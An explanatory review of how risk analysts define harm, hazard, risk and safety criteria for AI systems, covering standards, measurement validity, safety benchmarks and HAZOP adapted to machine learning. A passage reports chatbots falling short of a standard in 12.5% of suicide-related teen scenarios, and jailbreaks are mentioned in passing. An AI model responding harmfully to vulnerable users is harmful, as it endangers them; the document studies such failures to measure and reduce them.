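# Defining hazards and safety criteria for AI systems in sociotechnical risk analysis

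## What risk analysts mean by harm, hazard and risk

Sociotechnical risk analysis is the study of how systems that combine people, organisations and technology cause harm, and how to prevent it. Its methods come from safety engineering, where analysts developed them for weapons, aircraft and industrial plants. Researchers now apply them to artificial intelligence systems, such as those that score loan applicants, steer cars or advise police forces. Before anyone can call such a system unsafe, someone has to decide which of its properties to watch, which conditions count as hazards, and at what value a condition becomes unacceptable. A safety criterion is a statement of what must be true of a property for the system to count as safe in that respect.

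Risk analysts were using the terms harm, hazard and risk before today's AI systems existed. In ordinary speech the three words mean nearly the same thing. Analysts distinguish them, but not all in the same way, and they disagree in particular about what kind of thing a hazard is.

### A chemical plant and a town

A plant might store a toxic gas a few kilometres from a town. If the gas escapes, people in the town will breathe it and fall ill if the wind is blowing towards them, but not if it is blowing the other way.

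*Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. ISO and IEC, the two main international bodies for technical standards, wrote it for people who draft safety standards for products of any kind. In this case, the harm is the illness in the town. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", which at the plant means the stored gas, from the day the tank is full. The escape of the gas is a hazardous event. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. On a natural reading, the townspeople are in one whenever the wind would carry escaping gas to them, and the workers inside the fence are in one on every shift.

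Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose engineers expect one serious gas escape every 50 years, a probability of 0.02 in any year. The wind blows towards the town a quarter of the time, and when gas reaches the town, the siren fails to get people indoors in time in 40% of cases. If these events are independent, the yearly probability that townspeople fall ill is 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.002, or once in 500 years.

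If the plant were at a site where the wind blows towards the town only one day in ten, the probability would fall to 0.0008, or once in 1,250 years. The hazard would be the same, because the tank, the gas and the illness would not have changed, but the risk would have dropped by more than half. These estimates also depend on the assumption that pipe breaks are independent of wind direction. If the pipes at the first site tend to break in storms that blow inland over the town, nearly every escape happens when the wind is blowing towards the town, and the probability approaches 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, four times the original estimate.

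ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", so a plant with a full tank can be safe. They say "safe" is often misunderstood to mean protected from all hazards, so they advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". They also say that how much risk is tolerable depends on society's current values. An engineer can estimate the 0.002, but the estimate alone does not settle whether the town should tolerate that risk.

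### Four definitions of a hazard

In Guide 51, a hazard is a source, meaning a thing or a property of a thing. Engineers who work on American weapons use a different definition. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard usually called MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a "real or potential condition" that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an unplanned event or series of events that ends in death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. A corroded relief valve at the plant is a hazard in this sense, and so is a valve that could corrode, because the condition may be only potential. The wording may change. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had listed 62 gaps in the standard and was considering whether to revise or replace it.

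STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding hazards in how people and machines control one another. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the surroundings. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, including an injury, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. In the handbook's example of a chemical plant, the designers can control whether gas escapes but not the wind, so the escape is a hazard regardless of the wind. A full tank would not be a hazard, because the plant has to hold chemicals in order to work, and the handbook uses the term only for states that a system should never enter.

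The definitions also use different verbs. Defining a hazard as a condition that "could" lead to a mishap prompts the analyst to ask how likely the mishap is. STPA's definition, a state that "will" lead to a loss in the worst surroundings, requires only that such surroundings can arise, so an analyst can list the gas escape as a hazard without data on wind directions.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has published definitions specific to AI. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an AI incident as a case where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events where the system's development, use or malfunction could plausibly lead to harm, so near misses count as hazards. For example, if a medical chatbot recommended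 a lethal dose, that would be an AI hazard if a pharmacist caught the mistake and an AI incident if the patient took the dose.

| Source | What a hazard is | Kind of thing | At the chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | A potential source of harm | Source | The stored gas |
| Department of Defense | A real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap | Condition | A relief valve that has corroded or could corrode |
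| Leveson and Thomas (STPA) | A system state that leads to a loss in the worst surroundings | State | Gas is escaping |
| Perset and Aranda (OECD) | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident | Event or circumstance | By analogy, an escape that the wind carried away from the town |

The rows are less distinct than they look in the table. Perset and Aranda add that AI hazards include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, which sound much more like standing sources of harm than like events. They also count AI-related risks as hazards if those risks could lead to incidents, which combines hazard and risk, two ideas that Guide 51 separates.

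The definitions vary largely because they serve different purposes. The OECD wanted common terms for a public monitor of AI incidents, so it needed to define things that people can date and report. Leveson and Thomas write for designers, who need conditions they can rule out before anything has happened. The definitions still share the idea that a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm but need not have done so yet. A system is in a hazardous state when a hazard is present in it, whereas a hazardous situation, as Guide 51 uses the term, depends on who or what is exposed. If gas escapes from a plant and blows out over empty land, the plant is in a hazardous state, but the townspeople are not in a hazardous situation.

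Differences over harm may matter more for AI than those over hazards. If a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, the person is not injured and nothing they own is damaged, so there is no harm under a strict reading of the definition in Guide 51. The OECD's list of harms includes disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and breaches of laws that protect fundamental and labour rights, and Perset and Aranda place financial harm under harm to property. The refusal can count as a harm on that list. An analyst who adopts the narrower definition will never list unequal lending as a hazard, because under that definition it leads to no harm.

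### Sociotechnical systems and emergence

A real plant involves operators, a maintenance budget, inspectors and a planning office that let the town grow towards it, as well as gas, valves and wind. A system is sociotechnical when its behaviour depends on people, organisations and rules as well as on technology. Engineers have long counted people among the parts of a system. The Department of Defense's definition, for example, includes personnel, data and services alongside hardware and software. For AI, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists technical AI artefacts, human agents and institutions as the parts of a system. In a welfare office, the artefact might be a model that scores claims for fraud, the agent a caseworker who reads the score, and the institutions the law on fraud and the appeals procedure.

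Safety engineers describe safety in such systems as an emergent property, one that arises from the way the parts interact. Leveson and Thomas contrast it with weight, which can be found by weighing an object's parts separately and adding up the results. They describe several accidents and breakdowns in which it is hard to find any part that failed. In one, a rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Customers drove the cars onto a ferry and switched off their engines. When the ferry sailed, the devices disabled the cars, as their makers intended, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

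Leveson (2011) concludes in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The ferry shows why it is not sufficient. It is not necessary either, because a pump that breaks down every week may still be safe if it closes the gas line each time.

Dobbe gives an AI example, a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016. A Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway, killing the Tesla's driver. US accident investigators found that the car's control system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck". They also found that the design let drivers stop attending to the road for long periods. Judged against its design, the software had not malfunctioned. The danger came from combining a system that could not recognise crossing traffic with a driver who was able to look away while using it. The case is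 less clear-cut than the ferry, because the investigators also found that both drivers had made errors.

The same problem can arise without a crash, as in predictive policing, where a model forecasts where crime is likely or who is likely to commit it. Developers can adjust the model until its output satisfies some measure of fairness. But if officers use their discretion as before, they keep making more arrests in neighbourhoods that the police already watch too closely, and those arrests become data for the next version of the model. Testing the model alone would not reveal this feedback loop. Dobbe's remedy is to draw the system boundary wide enough to include the sources of the data and the people who act on the output.

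Examining components can still be useful. Leveson and Thomas accept that analysing parts one by one worked well enough for older electromechanical systems, whose parts interact in simple and known ways. But a good result for one component does not by itself show that the whole system is safe.

### From a component to a harm

Analysts can only take measurements at particular points in a system, such as a model's error rate or how often users accept its advice, while harm arises from the system as a whole. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) connect these measurements to harm through a chain of definitions that runs from component to attribute, measure, criterion, hazard and harm. They used the chain to sort 791 published measures of whether AI systems live up to ethical principles.

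The component may be the data, the model, its output, the user's interaction with that output, or the full system. An attribute is an observable property of the component, and a measure is a procedure that gives the attribute a value. The criterion is the standard an analyst uses to judge whether that value is within safe bounds, and the threshold is the value at which the system stops meeting the criterion. A breach of the criterion can signal a hazardous state, which can lead to harm. Rismani and colleagues define harm, following earlier work by Shelby and others, as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world".

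In a hypothetical example, a bank's lending software approves 500 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 350 of 1,000 from another.

- **Component:** the software's output.
- **Attribute:** the way approvals fall across the two groups.
- **Measure:** a comparison of approval rates, here 35% against 50%, a ratio of 0.70.
- **Criterion:** the rates should be equal or close to it. A common rule of thumb puts the threshold at a ratio of 0.80, so this software fails.
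- **Hazard:** one group systematically receives fewer loans.
- **Harm:** people in that group lose money or opportunities because they could not borrow.

The ratio of 0.70 is evidence of the hazard, but it does not show that anyone was harmed, and a ratio of 0.85 would not rule out harm. To establish whether there was harm, analysts would need to know whether the people refused could have repaid, whether another bank lent to them, and what they had to give up.

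Rismani and colleagues define a hazard in this chain as a condition in which one or more attributes "deviate from expected parameters" and so create the potential for a harmful outcome. They cite Leveson's book and the STPA handbook in support, but neither source defines a hazard that way. The handbook's definition does not mention expectations, and Leveson and Thomas warn against writing hazards as deviations from specified functions, since the specification may be wrong. The definition that Dobbe quotes from *Engineering a Safer World* is almost word for word the same as the handbook's.

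Part of the gap between the definitions may be wording. If "expected parameters" means the safe bounds that a criterion sets, then a gas escape deviates from them and the definitions largely agree. If it means what the designers specified or foresaw, the definitions differ. Suppose the plant's operating manual lets the staff vent gas every Tuesday. Venting on a Tuesday follows the manual, but the plant is still in a hazardous state under STPA's definition. Similarly, the bank's developers may have trained the software on past lending decisions and fully expected an approval rate of 35% for the second group. The software then performs as they expected but fails the 80% rule, so whether its output counts as a deviation depends on whose expectations the analyst uses.

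## Choosing the attributes of an AI system and measuring them

An analyst can set a safety criterion only for something observable, and what is observable depends on where the system boundary lies. The boundary encloses the parts that the analyst's side can control, and everything outside it is the environment.

In a hypothetical hospital, software recommends drug doses and a pharmacist checks each recommendation before a nurse gives the drug. If the system boundary includes only the software, the analyst can examine the patient records it relies on, the model and the recommended doses, but not how carefully the pharmacists check those doses. Including the pharmacists adds user interaction as a component, with attributes such as how often they accept a wrong dose. If the boundary includes the whole ward, with its nurses, staffing rules and error reports, the analyst can count overdoses per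 year, which is an attribute of the full system.

The choice of attribute can determine whether a change to the system looks like an improvement. Suppose the software makes 50 dangerous recommendations a year and the pharmacists stop 97% of them, so an average of 1.5 dangerous doses a year reach patients. The supplier then delivers a new model that makes only 20 dangerous recommendations a year. The pharmacists come to trust it and stop only 80% of them, so an average of four dangerous doses a year reach patients. Counting only the software's dangerous recommendations would show a 60% improvement, even though the number of dangerous doses reaching patients has more than doubled.

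Wide boundaries also have drawbacks. Studying user interaction means watching or questioning people, and a yearly count of overdoses comes late and does not show which part to fix. Rismani and colleagues draw on earlier work by Barocas and others, in which measurements of the whole system reveal harms in use and measurements of components help to find their causes.

### From "safe" to a requirement that someone can test

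The hospital's managers may ask for a "safe" dosing system, but that requirement is too vague to test. *Common Concepts Underlying Safety, Security, and Survivability Engineering* (Firesmith, 2003) describes a method for turning such terms into measurable quantities. Firesmith wrote it at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre sponsored by the US Department of Defense. The paper defines systems broadly. A bank's system, for example, includes the tellers, their procedures and the training they need, because the greatest weakness is often in how people use the technology.

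Firesmith's quality model starts with a quality factor, a high-level characteristic such as safety, security or usability. (He also calls this a "quality attribute", although it is far broader than an observable attribute like an error rate.) A subfactor is a major part of a factor. Firesmith defines safety as the degree to which a system prevents accidental harm, detects it and reacts properly to it, so prevention can be one subfactor of safety. A quality criterion, the next level down, is a specific description that "provides evidence either for or against" the factor or subfactor. A quality metric quantifies the criterion. A quality requirement combines a criterion with the minimum value that its metric must reach.

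One of his examples is an automated tape library, a machine with moving parts that handle data tapes. A technician sometimes has to remove a tape from it. Management might begin with the goal that the system must not injure its users. A policy narrows this to the rule that the moving parts must not injure the technician at work. The engineers then write the requirement that the moving parts stay still on at least 99.99% of the occasions when the technician removes a tape.

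The policy is about preventing injuries, which are harms, while the requirement limits a hazard, the movement of a part near someone's hand. Engineers can count these movements in a test without hurting anybody. Putting a number in the requirement also makes it clear that someone must decide how many movements to accept, which the word "safe" left unstated. A technician who removes 50 tapes a day on 250 days a year reaches into the machine 12,500 times, so a requirement of 99.99% still permits 1.25 movements a year.

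The same levels work for an AI attribute, such as the pharmacists' reliance on wrong recommendations.

| Level | Tape library | Dosing system |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | Safety | Safety |
| Subfactor | Prevention of accidental harm | Prevention of accidental harm |
| Criterion | Moving parts stay still while the technician removes a tape | Pharmacists stop any recommended dose above the drug's safe maximum |
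| Metric | Percentage of removals without movement | Percentage of planted dangerous doses that pharmacists stop |
| Requirement | At least 99.99% | At least 99% |

To apply the metric, the hospital could plant 400 dangerous recommendations among ordinary ones in a training copy of its ordering system, where no patient is at risk. If the pharmacists stop 388 of them, the result is 97% and the system fails the 99% requirement. That threshold has to come from a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, which the quality model does not supply.

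Firesmith's criterion contains no number. *Safety-Related Requirements And Their Relationships To Other Types Of System Requirements* (Firesmith, 2013), a set of slides for a workshop on software certification, lists quality criteria and quality thresholds as separate parts of a requirement. Later writing on AI uses the word "criterion" differently. Rismani and colleagues, who cite another of Firesmith's papers, apply it to the "threshold or standard" itself.

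The difference affects how much a reader can conclude from a paper that provides "a criterion". For example, Rismani and colleagues found in the literature the criterion that good explanations of a model's decisions should be sparse. This is a criterion in the 2003 sense, since it describes what would count as evidence of quality. But it contains no threshold, so two analysts could accept it and still disagree about whether an explanation with six factors is sparse enough.

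### Whether a measure captures the property it names

Instead of planting errors, the hospital could have sent its pharmacists a questionnaire asking how carefully they check the software's recommendations. Both methods produce a percentage that could be called "reliance", but a pharmacist who sincerely reports checking everything may still miss planted errors. In social science, a construct is the property that a measure is supposed to capture, and a measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures that property. According to *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), Jacobs and Wallach applied these ideas to fairness in AI in 2021, arguing that many fairness harms arise from mismatches between a construct and its measurement.

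*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, points out that a test can reproduce the same score while systematically missing part of the construct it is meant to measure. For example, a questionnaire on checking habits might give the hospital 95% every year and still miss some of those habits.

Perspective API, a free service that scores the toxicity of text, is an unusually well-documented example. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run it since 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. Some researchers used it to study online debate, others to filter language models' training text, and others to grade the models' output.

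Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. But the instructions for labelling the training examples allowed people to mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. If 200 comments are rude, 100 are likely to drive people away, and 60 are both, the published definition covers 60 comments and the labelling rule covers 200 + 100 − 60 = 240. A model trained on such labels learns a much broader property than the published definition describes.

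The definition itself is flawed because it assumes that toxic comments drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds, which suggests that some of it holds readers' attention. The service also scores text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. In Jigsaw's early tests, it scored the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it disproportionately flagged African-American English and slurs reclaimed by the groups they once targeted. A platform that removed comments based on these scores could silence some of the people it meant to protect.

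Another difficulty is what a score means. Perspective returns a number between 0 and 1, and researchers often count a comment as toxic above some cut-off, such as 0.7. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments of which half were toxic. Suppose that in this balanced set a score of 0.7 really does mean a 70% chance of toxicity, or odds of 7 to 3. On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, those odds shrink by a factor of 5/95:

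(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.12

Odds of 0.12 correspond to a probability of about 11%, so roughly nine in ten of the forum's comments that score 0.7 would not be toxic.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark, although the text was the same. Hartmann and colleagues caution that the amount of criticism of Perspective does not show that it was worse than tools nobody can inspect, because Jigsaw published far more about its tool than its competitors did about theirs.

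Analysts can also look for validity problems by comparing measures. Two measures of the same construct should largely agree with each other and agree less with measures of other constructs. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to benchmarks (sets of test items with a scoring rule). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Benchmarks for a capability such as reasoning ranked the models in similar orders. Correlations among benchmarks that shared a safety label, such as bias or refusal, were often weak and frequently near or below zero.

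The bias benchmark BBQ includes an item in which Maria and John often go to the gym together and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly about what the passage supports. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). They also report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model. A company could therefore report that its model is less biased when the model has mainly improved at reading comprehension.

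Another case resembles the comparison of approval rates at a bank. In this benchmark, a model uses details such as age, race and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and any gap between groups in the predictions lowers its score. A model that reflects past income inequality more accurately may show larger gaps and so score worse. The analyst's definition of fairness determines whether those gaps count as bias or accuracy.

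Benchmarks can be sound even if they agree only weakly. Desai and colleagues note that bias may be several different things, and sound measures of different kinds of bias need not agree. Their comparison also does not control for general ability, which may raise a model's scores on many tests at once. But developers often leave unclear what a benchmark is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and others of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which relied on a contested definition or had none. Slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

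### What 791 measures look at

Rismani and colleagues examined which attributes computing researchers choose to measure. They searched two large collections of computing papers for work published between January 2017 and August 2023, followed citations to find more, and asked three experts for suggestions. After screening 1,618 papers and reading 593 in full, they kept 257. Each proposed a way to assess whether an AI system satisfies one of eleven ethical principles, such as fairness, privacy or dignity. The 257 papers contained the 791 measures, which the team sorted along the chain from component to harm.

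| Component | Share of measures | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 16.2% | How prominently people from different groups appear in training images |
| Model | 57.3% | How strongly the model's internal representations link words with stereotypes |
| Output | 42.6% | The ratio of favourable decisions between two groups |
| User interaction | 25.4% | How often users follow the system's suggestions |
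| Full system | Few | Total energy consumption |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one measure can concern several components. Most of the full-system measures (15) are about environmental sustainability. Energy, like weight, is easy to add up across parts, so these measures reveal little about dangers that arise from how the parts interact.

Researchers also observe different things depending on the principle they start from. Most fairness measures (87.5%) assess the model or its output, whereas nearly all trust measures (96.4%) assess user interaction. Fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together account for about 90% of the collection. A hospital team looking under "fairness" would find many measures that compare error rates between groups of patients, but very few that show whether pharmacists had stopped checking, which the team would have to look for under "trust".

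Only 213 measures, or 26.9%, had an explicit criterion. Few of the papers that stated one discussed what threshold would be appropriate, so an analyst could use an even smaller share of the measures to pass or fail a system, though Rismani and colleagues do not quantify that share. Most of the stated criteria concern equality between groups. Exact equality is rarely achievable, so practitioners rely on a rule of thumb, such as the 80% ratio, or on their own judgement.

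Most seriously, Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had empirically traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced. For example, the HONEST score is the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. It can indicate a hazard, but it does not show whether anyone read the sentences or how they affected those who did. About 17% of the measures rely on people's own reports, such as how fair a decision seemed. These are closer to lived experience, but the researchers had difficulty saying which hazards they signal, and people's impression of a system can differ from how well it works.

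The review searched the computing literature. It shows that computing researchers tend to propose measures without evidence connecting them to harm, but such evidence may exist in other fields. For example, a study that followed patients or borrowers for years after an automated decision might well appear in a medical or economics journal.

The collection also closed in February 2024, so it misses more than two years of work on chatbots and AI agents. It covers only peer-reviewed papers on AI without a physical body, which leaves out robots. Sorting the measures also involved judgement: two researchers coded the first 100 independently and agreed on an approach, then the lead author coded most of the rest. Different coders might well move some measures between "model" and "output", but they would be very unlikely to turn the few full-system measures into a large group.

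### Safety benchmarks and how often failures occur

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a more recent review of 210 benchmarks that test AI systems for harmful behaviour, covers part of the missing period. The reviewers collected papers from machine-learning, language and AI ethics conferences and from a preprint server, and coded them in batches. They found no new patterns in method after 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure.

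They sorted the benchmarks by whether safety testers were aware of a risk and whether anyone understood it. Most of the benchmarks, 170 (81%), tested only known risks, for instance with a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). Another 33 searched for new forms of risks that people already expected. Five dealt with problems that other researchers had documented but safety testers had overlooked, such as the loss of accuracy when a model meets data unlike its training data. Only two had designs that could reveal a risk nobody had foreseen. The hospital's test has the same limitation if the only planted errors are overdoses, because it will not reveal whether pharmacists miss dangerous combinations of drugs.

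Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) reduce safety to a rate of passes and failures. On these benchmarks, a model that gives mildly insulting answers to ten prompts in a thousand gets the same score as one that explains how to make a poison in ten. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. 143 of the 210 test only a single exchange, so they would miss a harm that builds up over a long conversation.

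Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative. Stopping when no new patterns appear is a good way to discover the kinds of problem that exist, but it does not make the sample representative. The figure of 81% for these 210 benchmarks may therefore also not hold for all safety benchmarks.

They propose a correction for one weakness of pass rates. A benchmark might contain equal numbers of prompts about self-harm and about sexual content, while real users ask about one far more often than the other. To estimate how often a failure would occur in use, Yu and colleagues multiply the benchmark's failure rate by the share of real queries that fall into the category:

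calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the proportion of harmful prompts that the model declines, so 1 minus that rate is the proportion it does not decline. In the example, the refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real interactions with chatbots. The model is Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024 and is long out of date, so the figures only illustrate the arithmetic.

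Two results in the paper's main table do not follow from the formula. The table gives refusal rates of 0.806 for violence and extremism and 0.848 for sexual content. With the listed prevalences, these rates give 0.194 × 0.0079 = 0.0015 and 0.152 × 0.0593 = 0.0090, but the printed results are 0.0115 and 0.0012. A fuller table in the appendix has the two refusal rates the other way round. With those rates, the formula gives 0.0012 for violence and extremism and 0.0115 for sexual content, so the main table evidently has the rates and results of its last two rows swapped. The corrected calculation follows.

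| Category | Refusal rate | 1 − refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.0005 | 0.000011 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.049 | 0.0014 | 0.000069 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.152 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.194 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 | 11,500 |

Because of this error, the printed results make violence and extremism more than 160 times as frequent as hate and toxicity, a comparison Yu and colleagues make in their main text. The corrected ratio is about 17. Their general point still holds, because the categories differ greatly in frequency even though all their refusal rates are above 0.8. Self-harm and sexual content differ by a factor of about 1,050. The model's failure rate accounts for a factor of only 9, and the prevalence of the queries for a factor of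 119.

The formula assumes that the benchmark's prompts resemble what real users type in the same category. If most of the sexual content in WildChat were mild romantic fiction, a failure rate from prompts about prohibited material would not apply to it. Firesmith had a similar problem with security requirements. One of his required a system to protect personal data at least 99.9% of the time against an hour of unsophisticated attacks, and he warned that the attacks specified for a test may not match those the system will face. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and present the calculation as a rough comparison.

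A response can be harmless without being a refusal. AIR 2024 scores refusals 1, ambiguous responses 0.5 and compliance 0, and its refusal rate counts only the responses that score 1. The formula therefore treats every ambiguous response as a failure, so the frequencies overestimate how often the system gives harmful answers.

The formula also omits severity. Self-harm has the lowest frequency in the table, but an analyst who thinks that one bad answer about self-harm does 2,000 times as much damage as one about sexual content would still deal with it first. Yu and colleagues extend the calculation by also multiplying by severity. For example, they estimate what copyright violations might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users by multiplying a failure rate of 0.6% by the prevalence of jailbreak attempts, the platform's yearly queries, the chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit, and the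 typical damages. The result, around $10,000 a year, is probably too low for an average, because the damages figure of $31,591 is a mean on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the rare awards in the millions.

They also built a small benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both fell below the chosen standard 12.5% of the time. The two models look equally safe by failure rate alone, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, because the researchers put its platform's share of use at 59% and that of Anthropic's platform at 3%. These are estimates of exposure, not counts of injured teenagers, and they rely on an AI grader that agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items.

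Some safety researchers object to this kind of calculation. Dobbe argues that multiplying probabilities may be the wrong approach when failures come from interactions between the parts. Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and then add safety margins and other kinds of analysis.

The reply is reasonable as long as the factors stay constant, but the dosing system shows that they may not. Before the new model arrived, an analyst could have multiplied its 20 dangerous recommendations by the 3% that pharmacists were then letting through and forecast 0.6 dangerous doses a year. The actual number was four, because the better model changed how the pharmacists behaved.

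## Hazards as deviations from expected behaviour

To judge whether a system's measured behaviour is a hazard, an analyst needs to know how the system should behave. Many methods take this from the design and treat departures from what the designers intended as hazards. The best known is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. It grew out of work at Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company, where three people studied the design of a phenol plant in 1963. They first looked for alternatives to each part of the design, and later switched to asking how each part could deviate.

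### How a HAZOP works

The team first divides the system into nodes, sections small enough that the team can state what each one should do. That statement is the design intent, for example "this pipe carries 200 litres of coolant a minute from the tank to the reactor". The team then lists the node's attributes, such as flow and temperature, and combines each with a set of guide words. For flow, "no" means the pipe carries no coolant, "less" means it carries too little, "reverse" means coolant runs back into the tank, and "other than" means the pipe carries some other liquid. "Early" and "late" apply to steps that must happen at a certain time. For every combination that makes sense, the team records possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and decides whether the safeguards are enough.

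The method assumes that problems arise only when something deviates from the design intent (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022, *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*).

An AI example is the electricity grid software studied in *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023). When a live wire touches dry ground or a tree, the leaking current can be too small to trip ordinary protection but large enough to start a wildfire. The software uses a neural network to check voltage and current readings for such faults and alerts a human operator, who decides what to do. Suppose the design intent is that the alarm identifies the faulty line within one minute and the operator then switches that line off. Six rows of an invented HAZOP might look like this.

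| Guide word and attribute | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | A line has a fault and the screen shows nothing | Too few faults on dry ground in the training data | A live wire starts a fire | Crews patrol lines in dry weather |
| More alarms | Alarms appear for healthy lines | Noisy sensors | The operator stops taking alarms seriously | A second sensor confirms each alarm |
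| Reverse action | The operator switches the faulty line back on | Ambiguous wording on the screen | The wire electrocutes a repair worker | The crew locks the switch open |
| Other than the right location | The alarm names a neighbouring line | An outdated map of the grid | Healthy line off, faulty line still live | The operator checks that the leak has stopped |
| Early alarm | The alarm appears during a brief, harmless disturbance | The software judges from too few readings | Homes lose power for nothing | The software waits for more readings |
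| Late alarm | The alarm appears after ten minutes | The software waits for too many readings | The fire has already spread | Engineers test the delay with staged faults |

The last two rows conflict because a longer wait prevents early alarms but causes late ones. The guide word "less" would add a row for an alarm with less evidence than the operator needs. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest addressing that problem with a dashboard that shows the readings behind each alarm.

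Whether false alarms count as deviations also depends on how the design intent is worded. Software that checks 100 lines once a minute makes about 52.6 million checks a year. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the operator sees about 526 false alarms a year. With five real faults in the same year, about 99% of the alarms are false, and an operator might understandably respond slowly. But if the specification allows one false alarm per 100,000 checks, the software is behaving as specified.

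The standard HAZOP guide words come from plants where liquids flow through pipes, so analysts have to reinterpret them for other systems. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) reports that the HAZOP standard has no guide words for the tasks of an automated vehicle. Qi and colleagues reinterpreted the guide words for the development of a machine-learning model, using an underwater robot that finds its own dock as their example. "Less" means too little data instead of too little water, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. They also analysed the robot, the development of its vision model and the model's internal layers separately. An analysis of the robot alone could identify "misclassification" as a cause, but it would not identify the labelling mistakes that led to it.

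Others have added new words. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, a presentation funded by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, proposes several, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". In an example about a self-driving factory cart, "misinterpretation" is used to identify the risk that the cart mistakes a shiny floor for open space. Such words are easier to apply to AI, but they are less likely to help a team find a problem nobody had thought of, as "reverse" can because it names no particular problem. A list of words like "drift", which names a problem AI engineers already know about, is closer to a checklist.

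There is no systematic way to choose guide words. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), how they are adapted depends on the expertise of whoever sets up the study, and the results become questionable if there are too many or too few guide words, or if the study's boundary is vague.

### Starting from parts that fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the components upwards. The analyst lists the parts of a system, the ways each can fail, and the effects of each failure on the whole. In the grid alarm, a voltage sensor can go dead, a data link can drop out and a screen can freeze. An analyst using FMEA would find all three, perhaps more reliably than one using HAZOP, but would be much less likely to notice that an operator has stopped believing the alarms, because no component has failed.

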